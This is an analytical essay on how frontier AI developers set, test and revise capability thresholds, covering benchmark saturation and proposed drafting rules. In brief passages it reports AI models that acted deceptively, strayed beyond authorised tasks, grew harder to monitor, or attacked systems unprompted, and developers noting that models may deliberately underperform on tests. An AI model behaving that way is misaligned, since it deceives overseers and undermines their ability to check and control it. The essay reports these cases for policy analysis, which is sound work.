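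GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a test stopping a release, but the test measured alignment rather than capability. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with a Critical rating, so it treated that rating as a reason for safeguards, but the failed alignment test as a reason not to release.

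OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release. In late September it was still working on the new rules, but it had described the method it wanted. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a detailed, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough, like those regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that safety cases for AI are not yet as rigorous as those in such industries.

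By November OpenAI was using safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* adds that OpenAI's most advanced training now takes place without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. A capability threshold has no effect until somebody finds that a model has reached it. If OpenAI has to make a safety case before every major run, a missed threshold does less damage, though the company still judges its own case.

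OpenAI also wants its competitors to accept similar checks. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show their safeguards are adequate before going past agreed levels of capability. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model, and Astra had become harder to monitor. The plan does not yet specify the capability level for this check or how to pass it.

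### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It calls the framework's thresholds *Critical Capability Levels*, and a model that reaches one may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. In the February 2025 version, for example, a model reached the first cybersecurity level if it could significantly assist major attacks and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more.

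The company sets an *alert threshold* below each level, a test result indicating that a model may soon reach that level. The games site could likewise start installing cameras when a program takes 40% of the points against club players, and require players to use them when it takes 50%. The warning helps only if tests are frequent enough to catch a model between the alert threshold and the level itself. Google DeepMind originally aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training.

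Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cybersecurity alert in 2025. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the Critical Capability Level but that a successor might do so within months, and it sped up its work on precautions. That August, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and the company released the model with additional safeguards while continuing to investigate. In November, Gemini 3 Pro set off the cybersecurity alert again, still without reaching the Critical Capability Level. Once successive models trigger the same alert, the alert no longer provides a warning, and the company has to rely on harder tests to tell how close a model is to the level.

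In September 2025, the third version of Google DeepMind's framework added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a dangerous scale. The company also reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a relevant level. For the levels that concern AI research, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use, whose dangers OpenAI's High rating did not cover.

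### Did a declared pass change what the company did?

At OpenAI, the two High ratings led to new safeguards. Because Astra might be Critical, OpenAI also paused some work on it for weeks, tightened security and restricted what the public could do with the model. OpenAI would probably have done some of this anyway after the Hugging Face breach, but it attributes the monitoring of all Astra's tool use directly to its 7 August finding. It still released Astra 27 days after saying that the model might be Critical, and before the UK institute had published either of its findings.

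Google DeepMind's 2025 results can't be used to answer the question in the same way, because the company declared alerts but did not declare that a model had reached a Critical Capability Level. According to the company, the alerts sped up its preparation, and for Deep Think they also led to precautions at release. Preparing early is less disruptive than stopping later, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a paused training run or a restricted product.

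An alert of this kind could have helped OpenAI, which had to strengthen its defences while Astra was already in development. But an alert gives advance warning only if some model reaches the alert level before any model reaches the dangerous one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released only about two months after Sol's ARC-AGI-3 record, succeeded in every run it finished. An alert based on success against that network would therefore have been triggered only when the dangerous level was also reached.

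## Changing a threshold after it is passed: correction or evasion

Researchers and companies have revised most of the tests and policies described so far, often soon after a system passed one or came close. Critics call this moving the goalposts. Their accusation has the form of an argument:

- People announced test T as the sign of ability A.
- A system passed T.
- The same people now deny that the system has A.
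- Therefore they are evading the result.

The first three lines can all be true even if the fourth is false, because people sometimes discover that a test was a poor sign of the ability. To support the accusation, a critic has to show that the people who rejected the test would have found fault with any test the system passed.

### The AI effect

The best evidence for that comes from the history of the field. The AI historian Pamela McCorduck, whom Chollet quotes, wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good draughts, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". This pattern is called the AI effect. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes an early case, in which calculating machines led psychologists to give arithmetic less weight in human intelligence tests.

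Alan Turing expected this reaction. In 1948 he wrote that when we can explain and predict what a machine does, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) gives this as one reason Turing wanted ordinary people rather than experts on machines as interrogators in his test.

Turing at first accepted chess as a test. In 1949 two of his critics, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, dismissed chess because it follows fixed rules and demanded mastery of language instead. Turing built the imitation game around their demand. Language models have now met it, and Gonçalves asks who would have claimed beforehand that learning and using language takes no intelligence. This version of the accusation is hard to answer, since sceptics cannot complain that an enthusiast picked an easy test. But it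 treats the sceptics of 1949 and those of today as one group, and it works only if the people who reject the test are the ones who proposed it.

In *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Astral Codex Ten, September 2024), the blogger Scott Alexander observes that a single advance tends to look like a mere trick, but that sceptics who dismiss a long run of advances look guilty of moving the goalposts. He suspects that intelligence is made of unintelligent parts, in which case finding the trick behind a success doesn't show that the success was fake. He extends the accusation to explaining away each sign that AI is dangerous, which could do far more harm than a philosophical mistake.

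If people were only correcting honest errors, we would expect some corrections to favour the machines, but historically most have gone against them. A less damning explanation is that people examine a test most closely when they dislike the result. OpenAI's staff looked for faults in the ARC-AGI-3 harness because their model's low score puzzled them, and they found some. Sceptics who are surprised by a pass look for ways in which the test was too easy. Even if every flaw they find is genuine, the record will still be biased if nobody looked for flaws of the opposite kind.

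### When a pass discredits the test

Chollet thinks the AI effect comes from confusing intelligence with its products. A chess program is a product of its programmers' intelligence, so on this view the critics who denied that Deep Blue could think were right, and chess was the wrong test. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) mentions a similar reading, in which revised tests reflect a better understanding of intelligence.

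Anyone can say after a pass that the test didn't show general ability, so the claim needs evidence beyond the pass itself. When o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, ARC Prize pointed to very easy tasks that the model still failed. It also predicted that o3 might score under 30% on the next version of the test, while a smart person would score over 95%. People could check both claims. By contrast, The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* argues that a computer can do only what people know how to order it to do, so its feats are evidence of human progress. A sceptic who holds this view isn't changing their standard when they dismiss a pass, because no performance would have met it. That also means nobody could write a threshold based on that view.

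Enthusiasts can also avoid committing to a standard. AGI Society points out that neither Jensen Huang nor Greg Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold when they announced the arrival of AGI in September 2026.

The ARC Prize Foundation openly plans to keep changing its tests. Writing about GPT-6 Astra's results, it said that as AI systems advance, "our benchmarks must advance with them". *ARC Prize 2025* describes the foundation's method as repeatedly finding tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI until nobody can find any more, at which point the foundation would accept that AGI had arrived.

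That is a reasonable research programme, and the foundation can show that its doubts predate o3's success. In his 2019 paper, Chollet warned that nobody had established what performance on the puzzles predicted about other activities and that programs might solve them with unintelligent shortcuts. He also wrote that an interactive format would be better. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in 2022. The rules that kept o3 from winning the grand prize were also public six months before its result. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* lists a 12-hour limit, no internet access and open-source code among the June 2024 rules. Critics can still point out that in the 2019 paper Chollet expected a program with human-level scores to handle a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations, although he called this claim "highly speculative".

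The foundation's end point would come far too late to serve as a trigger for safeguards. A system could be superb at hacking and still fail some puzzle that a child can do, and no safeguards would be required as long as somebody kept finding such puzzles.

### A month before and a month after

Suppose two companies test their models on the same 40 biology questions, and each has promised new safeguards if a model answers at least half of them correctly. Ten of the questions are too basic to measure anything relevant to weapons. Both companies remove them, the first a month before testing its model and the second a month after. Both models can answer the 10 basic questions and 14 of the others, which is 60% of the old test and 47% of the new one. The first company therefore never has to add safeguards, while the second escapes a duty it already had when it changed the test.

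The new test is equally good in both cases, but the companies chose this correction in different ways. Suppose that reasonable people could propose six corrections to the test, each with an independent 30% chance of bringing the score below the mark. A company that picks one without knowing the score has a 30% chance of escaping its duty. A company that knows the score can check all six, and has an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) of finding at least one that brings the score below the mark. The correction it chooses may be sound, but the fact that it lowers the score enough is little evidence that it is.

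Changing a threshold before the official test is weak protection against the charge of evasion, because developers often have a good idea of the score by then. Anthropic presented its February 2026 rewrite as a change made "before we reach these higher levels". But the rewrite dropped a threshold for AI research, and Anthropic was already finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached that threshold.

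*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for definitions of AGI. Whoever sets the threshold should fix it in advance, record every change, keep earlier results interpretable, and apply changes only to later results. Under that standard, the second company could improve its test, but it would still have to apply the safeguards to the model it had already tested.

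### A higher mark or a lost duty

The managers of the games site have promised that if a program takes 50% of the points against club players, they will put prize tournaments on camera within thirty days. A program now takes 55%. In one version, the managers raise the threshold to 65% and keep the promise about cameras. In another, they leave the threshold at 50% and agree that the program has passed it, but replace the promise with a "review of the policy".

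The first group will still use cameras if a program reaches 65%, while the second group won't use them however strong programs become. The second group may still look more honest, because only the first moved the mark. The first group could also be in the wrong. If cheats can already win prizes with the 55% program, the new mark leaves honest players exposed, and managers who raise the mark whenever a program reaches it have in effect abandoned the duty. But the first group can at least investigate how strong a program has to be before cheating pays. The second group has already accepted that the program is strong enough, so it needs a different defence, for example that cameras don't catch cheats or cost too much.

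### Four questions

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any revision:

1. Did anyone name the flaw before the result?
2. Is the target the same?
3. Does the consequence survive?
4. Would the same people have accepted the same reason if the result had gone the other way?

The last one is difficult because it concerns something that didn't happen, but a company's behaviour sometimes provides evidence. When OpenAI replaced a hacking test whose answers might have leaked, Astra's score fell sharply, but the company still rated the model Critical. It fixed a flaw that had inflated the score and did not use the fix to escape the duty.

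Some objections to a test result are valid only against a pass or only against a failure. For example, if a program can solve pronoun puzzles by a trick, that undermines a pass but not a failure. The objection that a test is too imprecise to settle anything applies to both, and people who raise it only against results they dislike are evading those results.

In the table, "none set" means that nobody had attached a consequence to the test.

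| Case | What changed | Flaw named before? | Same target? | Consequence survives? | Same reason for the opposite result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford games contest, after 2016 | Indicator: no longer run | No pass to revise | Yes | None set | Yes |
| GVGAI, criticised by a founder in 2024 | Indicator: rejected over its simulator | No pass to revise | Yes | None set | Probably |
| Atari, 2019–2020 | Pass mark: world records proposed | Yes, a year before | Yes | None set | Probably |
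| Gato, 2022 | Target: new tasks, not just many | Yes, in 2019 | No | None set | Unclear |
| Turing test, 2025 | Indicator: longer conversations | Yes, by 2022 | Mostly | None set | Unclear |
| Winograd schemas, 2022 | Indicator: rejected | By one critic, in 2011 | Yes | None set | Applies only to a pass |
| Metaculus' "weakly general" AI | Indicator: similar tests replace a defunct prize | Yes, in the early wording | Yes | None set | Yes |
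| ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3 | Indicator: new puzzles, then games | Yes, from 2019 | Yes | Yes, the prizes continued | Probably |
| ARC-AGI-3's second harness, 2026 | Indicator: more of the model's reasoning kept | No | Yes | Yes | Doubtful for OpenAI |
| OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause, 2026 | Consequence: removed | No verdict to revise | Dropped | No | Probably |
| Sanders bill, September 2026 | Target: beating people, not equalling them | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear |
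| Anthropic, 2024 | Indicator and pass mark; consequence for autonomy | Yes, no model had passed | Mostly | Partly | Yes, doubt meant more safeguards |
| Anthropic on AI research, 2026 | Target, pass mark and consequence | Partly | No | Only in part | No, doubt means no crossing |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Target: persuasion dropped; consequence: exception for rivals | Unclear | No | Partly | Unclear |
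| OpenAI on Astra, August 2026 | Consequence: details settled late | Yes, in 2025 | Yes | Yes, but it allowed release | Probably |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Target: manipulation added; consequence: wider reviews | No pass to revise | Yes, and one more | Yes | Probably |

Several of these answers are debatable, but on this record the accusation of moving the goalposts is weaker against researchers than against companies. Critics of the Atari baseline, the five-minute Turing test and ARC-AGI-1 had published their objections before the results they are accused of evading. The rejection of the Winograd schemas is harder to defend, because the researchers who rejected them in 2022 were still recommending them in 2020 and had ignored a clear warning.

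Anthropic's 2026 changes to its AI research threshold come closest to evasion. Some of its reasons concerned measurement, such as tests that could not settle whether a model was dangerous. Another was an "anti-regulatory political climate", which is a reason to doubt that others will share the burden but no reason to think the models are safer. That may justify a different response from the company, but not a higher threshold. In Anthropic's favour, it published both the changes and its reasons, and nobody had established that a model had passed the old threshold.

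The table omits the European Union's computing threshold because nobody has changed it. That threshold now covers many models far behind the best, so leaving a threshold alone can defeat its purpose just as changing it can.

### How long benchmarks last

Anyone who writes a benchmark into a policy should expect to revise it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models and judged 29 of them saturated. They measured how hard it is to tell the five best models apart:

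saturation = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

A test counts as saturated if its value is 0.7 or more. If the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93%, the value is 0.93 on a test with 400 questions and 0.70 on one with 10,000. Larger tests therefore stay useful longer. Size and age were the factors most consistently linked to saturation.

The total of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues counted questions. They used the square root of the number of questions so that a few huge benchmarks would not dominate, which treats a test of 10,000 questions as though it had 100. With the full number, the two-point gap in the example would be six standard errors wide and the value would be practically zero. When they tried the full number on their own data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same band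 out of five. The finding that some benchmarks wear out sooner than others is better supported than the claim that half of them have worn out.

Among benchmarks no more than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old. The difference is not statistically significant, but the first figure matters on its own because drafting a law can take two years. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference to saturation either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

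Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news if the test was valid and the models have mastered the task. A threshold based on a saturated test can also still be useful. If the five best models all score about 94%, the test cannot rank them, but it can show that all five are above a pass mark of 60%. A company that retires such a test because it has saturated is discarding a clear result. It would have a better case for retiring the test if it had used it to show that its models were below a dangerous level, because a test that every model passes can no longer show this.

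*Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) lists seven grounds for retiring or repairing a benchmark, including saturation, leaked questions, wrong answers and tasks that no longer matter. It cites a review of a widely used exam for language models that found errors in 57% of the virology questions examined. A company can legitimately correct such errors, provided it corrects those that lowered its model's score as well as those that raised it.

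Some researchers worry that companies keep flawed benchmarks too long because the scores make their models look good. When a high score triggers a burdensome duty, companies have the opposite motive and may retire a test too soon. Akhtar and colleagues want the makers of a benchmark to write the rules for revising or retiring it while designing it. San Joaquin and colleagues would also let outside bodies make the decision. For example, the EU's AI Office could publish a list of retired tests for dangerous abilities, with the reasons, the replacements and instructions for interpreting old results, and developers could appeal. That would work best for public benchmarks, because much of the evidence behind company thresholds comes from private tests, which an outside body could not judge without access to the questions and results.

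## How to write a threshold that still means something when it is passed

Many of the thresholds that failed or drifted did so for reasons their authors could have dealt with while drafting them. Seven rules cover most of those reasons:

1. Define the target by what the system would enable, not by a score.
2. Use several indicators of different kinds.
3. State the harness, the budget, the elicitation effort and the human baseline.
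4. Keep held-out tasks, and name who maintains them.
5. Say beforehand what a pass, a fail and an unclear result each trigger.
6. Attach a default consequence that holds until someone shows it is unnecessary.
7. Fix who may revise the threshold, when, and with what published reason.

Each rule has a cost, and reasonable people object to all of them. Several already appear in proposals from researchers, companies and governments.

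### What the system would enable

A threshold defined as 85% on a test becomes meaningless once the questions leak, even though the danger it was meant to mark hasn't changed. The threshold should therefore describe the danger, and a separate clause should specify the test.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) does this for six dangers, including large-scale hacking, persuasion and automated AI research. Its first "tripwire" is the one in the Carnegie Endowment's worked example, an AI that could stand in for an expert adviser and help an amateur make and release a catastrophic weapon. Because this tripwire specifies the user, the help and the harm, testers can replace an outdated test without changing the threshold. Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, also proposes that a danger should get a tripwire only if it carries a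 nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The precautions must also be hard to arrange, since a company can take easy ones without waiting for a trigger.

But nobody can measure "enable" directly. Karnofsky himself complains that phrases in the early company frameworks, such as "meaningfully improved assistance", leave a lot of room for interpretation. To reduce this ambiguity, Koessler and colleagues would start from an acceptable level of risk, trace the ways a model could cause harm, and work out which level of ability would raise the risk above the acceptable level.

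Suppose a government will accept one extra catastrophic attack every 1,000 years because of a model, and expects 20 people a year to attempt one. The model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 1/(1,000 × 20), or 0.005 percentage points. If the threshold were a 10% chance of success, those 20 people would succeed about twice a year. No trial could detect a change of 0.005 percentage points, so with these numbers the safeguards should start as soon as a model gives any measurable help.

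But the figure of 20 is a guess. If one person tries every five years instead, the permitted increase is a hundred times larger. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. To make the estimates harder to manipulate, they suggest that separate assessors each judge only one stage of an attack, such as acquiring or releasing the weapon.

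### Several indicators

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed one number for the whole industry. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by *perplexity* and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Unlike a count of training operations, the number reflects better methods as well as bigger computers.

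Perplexity would make a poor threshold by itself. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI made nearly all its progress in that period through training after pretraining and through models that reason before answering, so a perplexity threshold would have missed most of it.

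Perplexity also depends on how each company divides text into tokens. If one model's tokens are twice as long as another's, the two could predict a text equally well but have perplexities of 64 and 8, because each long token covers two short ones (8 × 8). Measuring per character would remove that difference, but the results would still depend on the choice of text. Mowshowitz nevertheless wants every leading developer to publish its figures, at first mainly to compare successive models from the same company, which is a sensible use for one indicator among several.

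Karnofsky proposes organising tests around a *limit eval*, the hardest test that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task that is as difficult as making a weapon. Testers then design tests that are easier to run and measure the skills needed to pass the limit eval. If the model does badly on those, they can stop. If it does well on the limit eval itself, no harder test remains, and Karnofsky argues that the developer should assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous ability.

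The cheap tests should be of different kinds, because a single method let language models pass three of the four tests in Metaculus' bundle. A trial with real people is unlikely to share the weaknesses of a written exam, but it is slow and expensive. Every extra test also gives a developer another result to choose from, so the threshold has to specify how the results are combined.

### Conditions and baselines

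The test budget in a threshold should match what a real attacker would spend, because the budget alone can decide the result. If the UK's AI Security Institute had stopped each attack on its Zero Energy network at $100, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes would have counted as failures. A criminal who hopes to extort millions will spend more than that. Only seven of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 addressed elicitation, which is how testers draw out a model's full ability.

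The frameworks also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. In biology, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Suppose 2% of novices would succeed at a task with the tools of 2021, 8% with AI models already on sale, and 9% with a new model. The new model adds seven percentage points over the 2021 tools and one over the models already on sale. A company that compares each new model with those already on sale could release a long series of models, each one point better than the last, and never reach a threshold of five points. Koessler and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. A fixed early baseline avoids both problems, though testers will find it harder every year to recruit people who are used to working without AI.

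A detailed specification can also become outdated. OpenAI tripled a model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, so a threshold that named the older harness would have kept measuring the lower score. The drafters should therefore set a minimum standard for the test setup, such as the developer's own product features, the best public harness and four weeks of work by experts. Scores from different years will then not be strictly comparable. That would be a problem for ranking systems, but it hardly matters for a threshold, which only has to show whether the system being tested has reached it.

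### Who keeps the tasks

Nobody was obliged to keep writing new games for GVGAI, and the Loebner Prize stopped while forecasters were still relying on its medal. A threshold that depends on held-out tasks should specify which organisation writes and replaces them, who funds that work, and that every result counts as unclear if the organisation stops. The organisation can also test for leaks by mixing old tasks with new ones. If a model does far better on the old tasks, those tasks have probably leaked into its training data.

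Developers know their own models best, but they should not do this job alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was calling for slower development while his company was winning the race. Amodei may still be right, but his company's position in the race is a good reason for somebody else to hold the test questions.

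Governments have so far taken on only part of this work. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains that California's law lets companies design their own risk management and empowers public bodies to verify their claims. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers help with practices that could later inform formal standards, but expressly does not seek to mandate requirements. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei's proposals for legislation include evaluators who work inside a company with an employee's access. Such evaluators could run secret tasks during training, when an outside laboratory may not yet have the model.

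The public can't find mistakes in secret questions. Reviewers could find the faulty virology questions in one widely used exam because it was public. A second group should therefore check secret questions, even though every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

### When the result is unclear

A typical threshold describes a pass and leaves readers to infer what other results mean. The hardest cases fall between a pass and a fail, like the model in the biology example that did well on a quick test but still had only a 44% chance of being dangerous. Drafters should define a fail as strictly as a pass, and count a low score as a fail only if the testers made the required effort. They should classify any result that is neither a pass nor a fail as unclear.

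A threshold should also specify what has to pass it. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the documents containing both statements. The two are compatible, but a safeguard that applied only to "a model that passes" would not have applied to any model.

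When a result is unclear, a precaution should apply by default until somebody shows that it is unnecessary. Anthropic's rule for doubtful cases worked this way until 2026. OpenAI's plan for shared safety checks would put the same burden of proof on the whole industry. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

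This default will delay some harmless models. Developers can fairly object that nobody can prove a negative, so a temporary precaution might never end. The threshold should therefore state what evidence would lift the default and set a date by which an outside panel must decide. If every unclear result stopped a company's work, its staff would have a strong motive to find the results clear. The default should therefore be less severe than a halt. A company is more likely to follow through if it only has to restrict the model to vetted users and monitor what they do.

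A vague default rule gives little protection, however strict it sounds. In 2024 a group of international scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A manager who clicks "yes" on a hundred requests an hour has explicitly approved each one, but has had little time to review it. The rule would need to specify who approves, what they see before deciding, and how they can refuse.

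### How early to act

The managers of the games site could only guess at the size of their safety margin. A developer can calculate one from the speed at which ability grows, the time between tests, and the time it takes to build safeguards:

trigger = danger level / 2^((time between tests + time to build safeguards) / doubling time)

METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of task AI can handle was doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can do tasks that take a skilled person 200 hours, the developer tests every two months, and safeguards take six months to build. Ability can then grow by a factor of 2^(8/3.6), or about 4.7, before protection is ready, so the trigger has to be near 43 hours. In the worst case, events run like this:

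| Month | Task length | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 43 hours | The model narrowly misses the trigger |
| 2 | 63 hours | The next test finds that it has passed, and work on safeguards starts |
| 8 | 200 hours | The safeguards are ready as the model becomes dangerous |

An early trigger is also easier to test, because nobody has to build and time many 200-hour tasks. Its drawback is that for months it restricts models that are not yet dangerous. The developer can shrink the margin by changing any of the three inputs:

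| Case | Growth before protection | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.7 times | 43 hours |
| Tests every month | 3.8 times | 52 hours |
| Safeguards ready in one month | 1.8 times | 112 hours |
| Ability doubles every 7.2 months | 2.2 times | 93 hours |
| Ability doubles every 2.5 months | 9.2 times | 22 hours |

Preparing safeguards in advance helps far more than testing more often, because it can cut up to six months, while more frequent testing can cut at most two. The fourth case quantifies an argument Amodei made in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which proposed slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that risk prevention can keep up. His principles for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, later included a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit would complement a fixed level, but METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic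 was so uncertain that a limit of "twice as fast" would be very hard to enforce.

The last case is the dangerous one. If the developer sets the trigger at 43 hours and ability turns out to double every 2.5 months, the model reaches 200 hours after about five and a half months. In the worst case, it then runs without safeguards for nearly two and a half more months.

A sudden jump in capability makes the margin useless. If one model handles 42-hour tasks and its successor handles tasks five times as long, the successor starts at 210 hours and skips the whole range in which the developer planned to prepare. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose eightfold between two OpenAI models about two months apart. A game score is not a task length, but the rise shows that progress can be abrupt. To allow for an eightfold jump followed by six months of ordinary growth, the developer would have to set the trigger at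 about 8 hours. It would then catch many models that pose no danger, and people would soon stop taking it seriously.

The better protection against jumps is to let nobody use a new model outside the test environment until testers have measured it and, if it has passed the danger level, until the safeguards work. This rule has to cover a company's own staff, because, as the AI Security Institute notes, risks now emerge during development itself. The rule is expensive. In the example, a company that had prepared no safeguards could have a finished model idle for six months while a rival sold a similar one. Testing partway through training can also break one large jump into several smaller ones.

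### Who may change it

All twelve of the frameworks that METR compared provide for updates, including those that their developers later weakened. It matters who can make which change. A developer should be able to tighten a threshold immediately. To loosen one, the developer should need an outside body's agreement, a notice period and a published reason, and the looser version should apply only to models that nobody has yet tested. The published reason should answer the four questions that help distinguish a correction from an evasion.

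The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, requires developers who sign it to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so a developer whose model passes the top tier has to add another, and the policy does not run out of thresholds. The code also asks for a safety margin that allows for gaps in the tests. However, developers set the tiers themselves, and they could meet the requirement with a top tier so high that it never matters.

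If thresholds are easier to tighten than to loosen, a faulty test could keep a useful product off the market for the whole notice period, and old restrictions would tend to pile up. A yearly review in which the outside body must renew or drop each threshold would help with the buildup. The body also needs the authority to decide how much danger people should live with. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows. The effect of such a rule would depend largely on whose confidence counts.

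### A weak threshold, rewritten

Consider a policy that requires "stronger safeguards" when "the model reaches human level on a general benchmark". Each phrase hides a choice:

| Phrase | What it leaves open | What to write instead |
|---|---|---|
| "the model" | Harness, budget, safeguards on or off | The strongest system that outside testers can build around it, at a stated cost |
| "reaches" | Average or best run, and what happens if the result is unclear | Separate definitions of a pass and a fail |
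| "human level" | Which people, with how much practice | The same kind of people, with and without the model |
| "on a general benchmark" | What danger the score stands for | A named harm, with two tests that differ in kind |
| "stronger safeguards" | Which ones, when, and who decides | A default from the first day, and a date for a decision |

The rewriting cannot begin until somebody decides what the policy is for. Suppose the company is worried that its model could help amateurs attack essential services. The threshold might then read as follows, with numbers that a real company would have to justify:

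1. This threshold concerns AI that would enable people without security training to take over the computer network of a well-defended hospital or power company.
2. A named outside laboratory tests each new model before anyone uses it elsewhere, and every two months after that. It switches off the model's safeguards, uses the best harness it can find or build in four weeks, and may spend $5,000 on each attempt.
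3. In the first test, the model attacks ten unpublished networks with weak defences. The laboratory replaces them every year, and a second laboratory checks them. A model that takes over none of the ten fails, and testing stops.
4. In the second test, 120 people with ordinary office computing skills have a month to attack a well-defended practice network. Half of them have the model and half have only the tools of 2021.
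5. The model passes if the group using it succeeds at least 10 percentage points more often. It fails if the top of the 95% range for the difference is below 10 points. Any other result is unclear, as is a test that nobody has finished.
6. Until a model fails, only vetted security professionals may use it, and the company monitors every session. If it passes, these limits remain until a separate test shows that the safeguards stop such attacks. If the result is still unclear after 90 days, an outside panel decides within 30 more.
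7. The company may tighten these terms at any time. It may loosen them only with the panel's agreement, after 60 days' notice and with a published reason, and never for a model that the laboratory has already tested.

The second test needs so many people because a small trial can rarely clear a model. If one person in each group of 20 succeeds, the measured difference is zero, but the 95% range extends about 13.5 percentage points either way, so the result is unclear. If three people in each group of 60 succeed, the range extends only about 8 points either way, which is narrow enough to clear the model. A company that wants to release its models therefore has a reason to pay for a large trial, which is the opposite of the usual incentive.

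This version has faults too. It takes seven paragraphs, while the old one was a phrase, and people could still dispute what "well-defended" means. A model that can take over a quarter of weak networks would still fail on all ten in the test about one time in eighteen, by chance. The threshold also covers only misuse by people, so a company worried about models that attack systems unprompted, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, would need another threshold with different tests.

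### Fixed lines or judgement

Some people would reject this whole exercise because they think fixed numbers do more harm than good. Developers train for the test or deliberately underperform on it, and the number stays the same while the technology changes, as has happened with Europe's computing threshold. Seven paragraphs drafted in 2026 could well look silly by 2028. Anthropic argued for flexibility when it dropped its fixed tests in 2024, and version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry rely on "a strong argument" for safety instead. Microsoft's framework also uses qualitative thresholds because they are flexible.

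Opponents reply that relying on judgement binds nobody, because a company under commercial pressure can always find an argument it considers strong, and outsiders have nothing to hold it to. Magic, which makes AI for programming, and Elon Musk's xAI have accordingly put far more weight on numerical benchmarks than most developers. Anthropic concedes much of this point, admitting that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It concludes that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are good enough. Without them, the flexible approach leaves each developer to judge its own arguments.

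Older industries combine the two. According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulation treats the yearly risk that a plant kills a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics say that standard is vague and stifles innovation, but it applies only between the two numerical limits.

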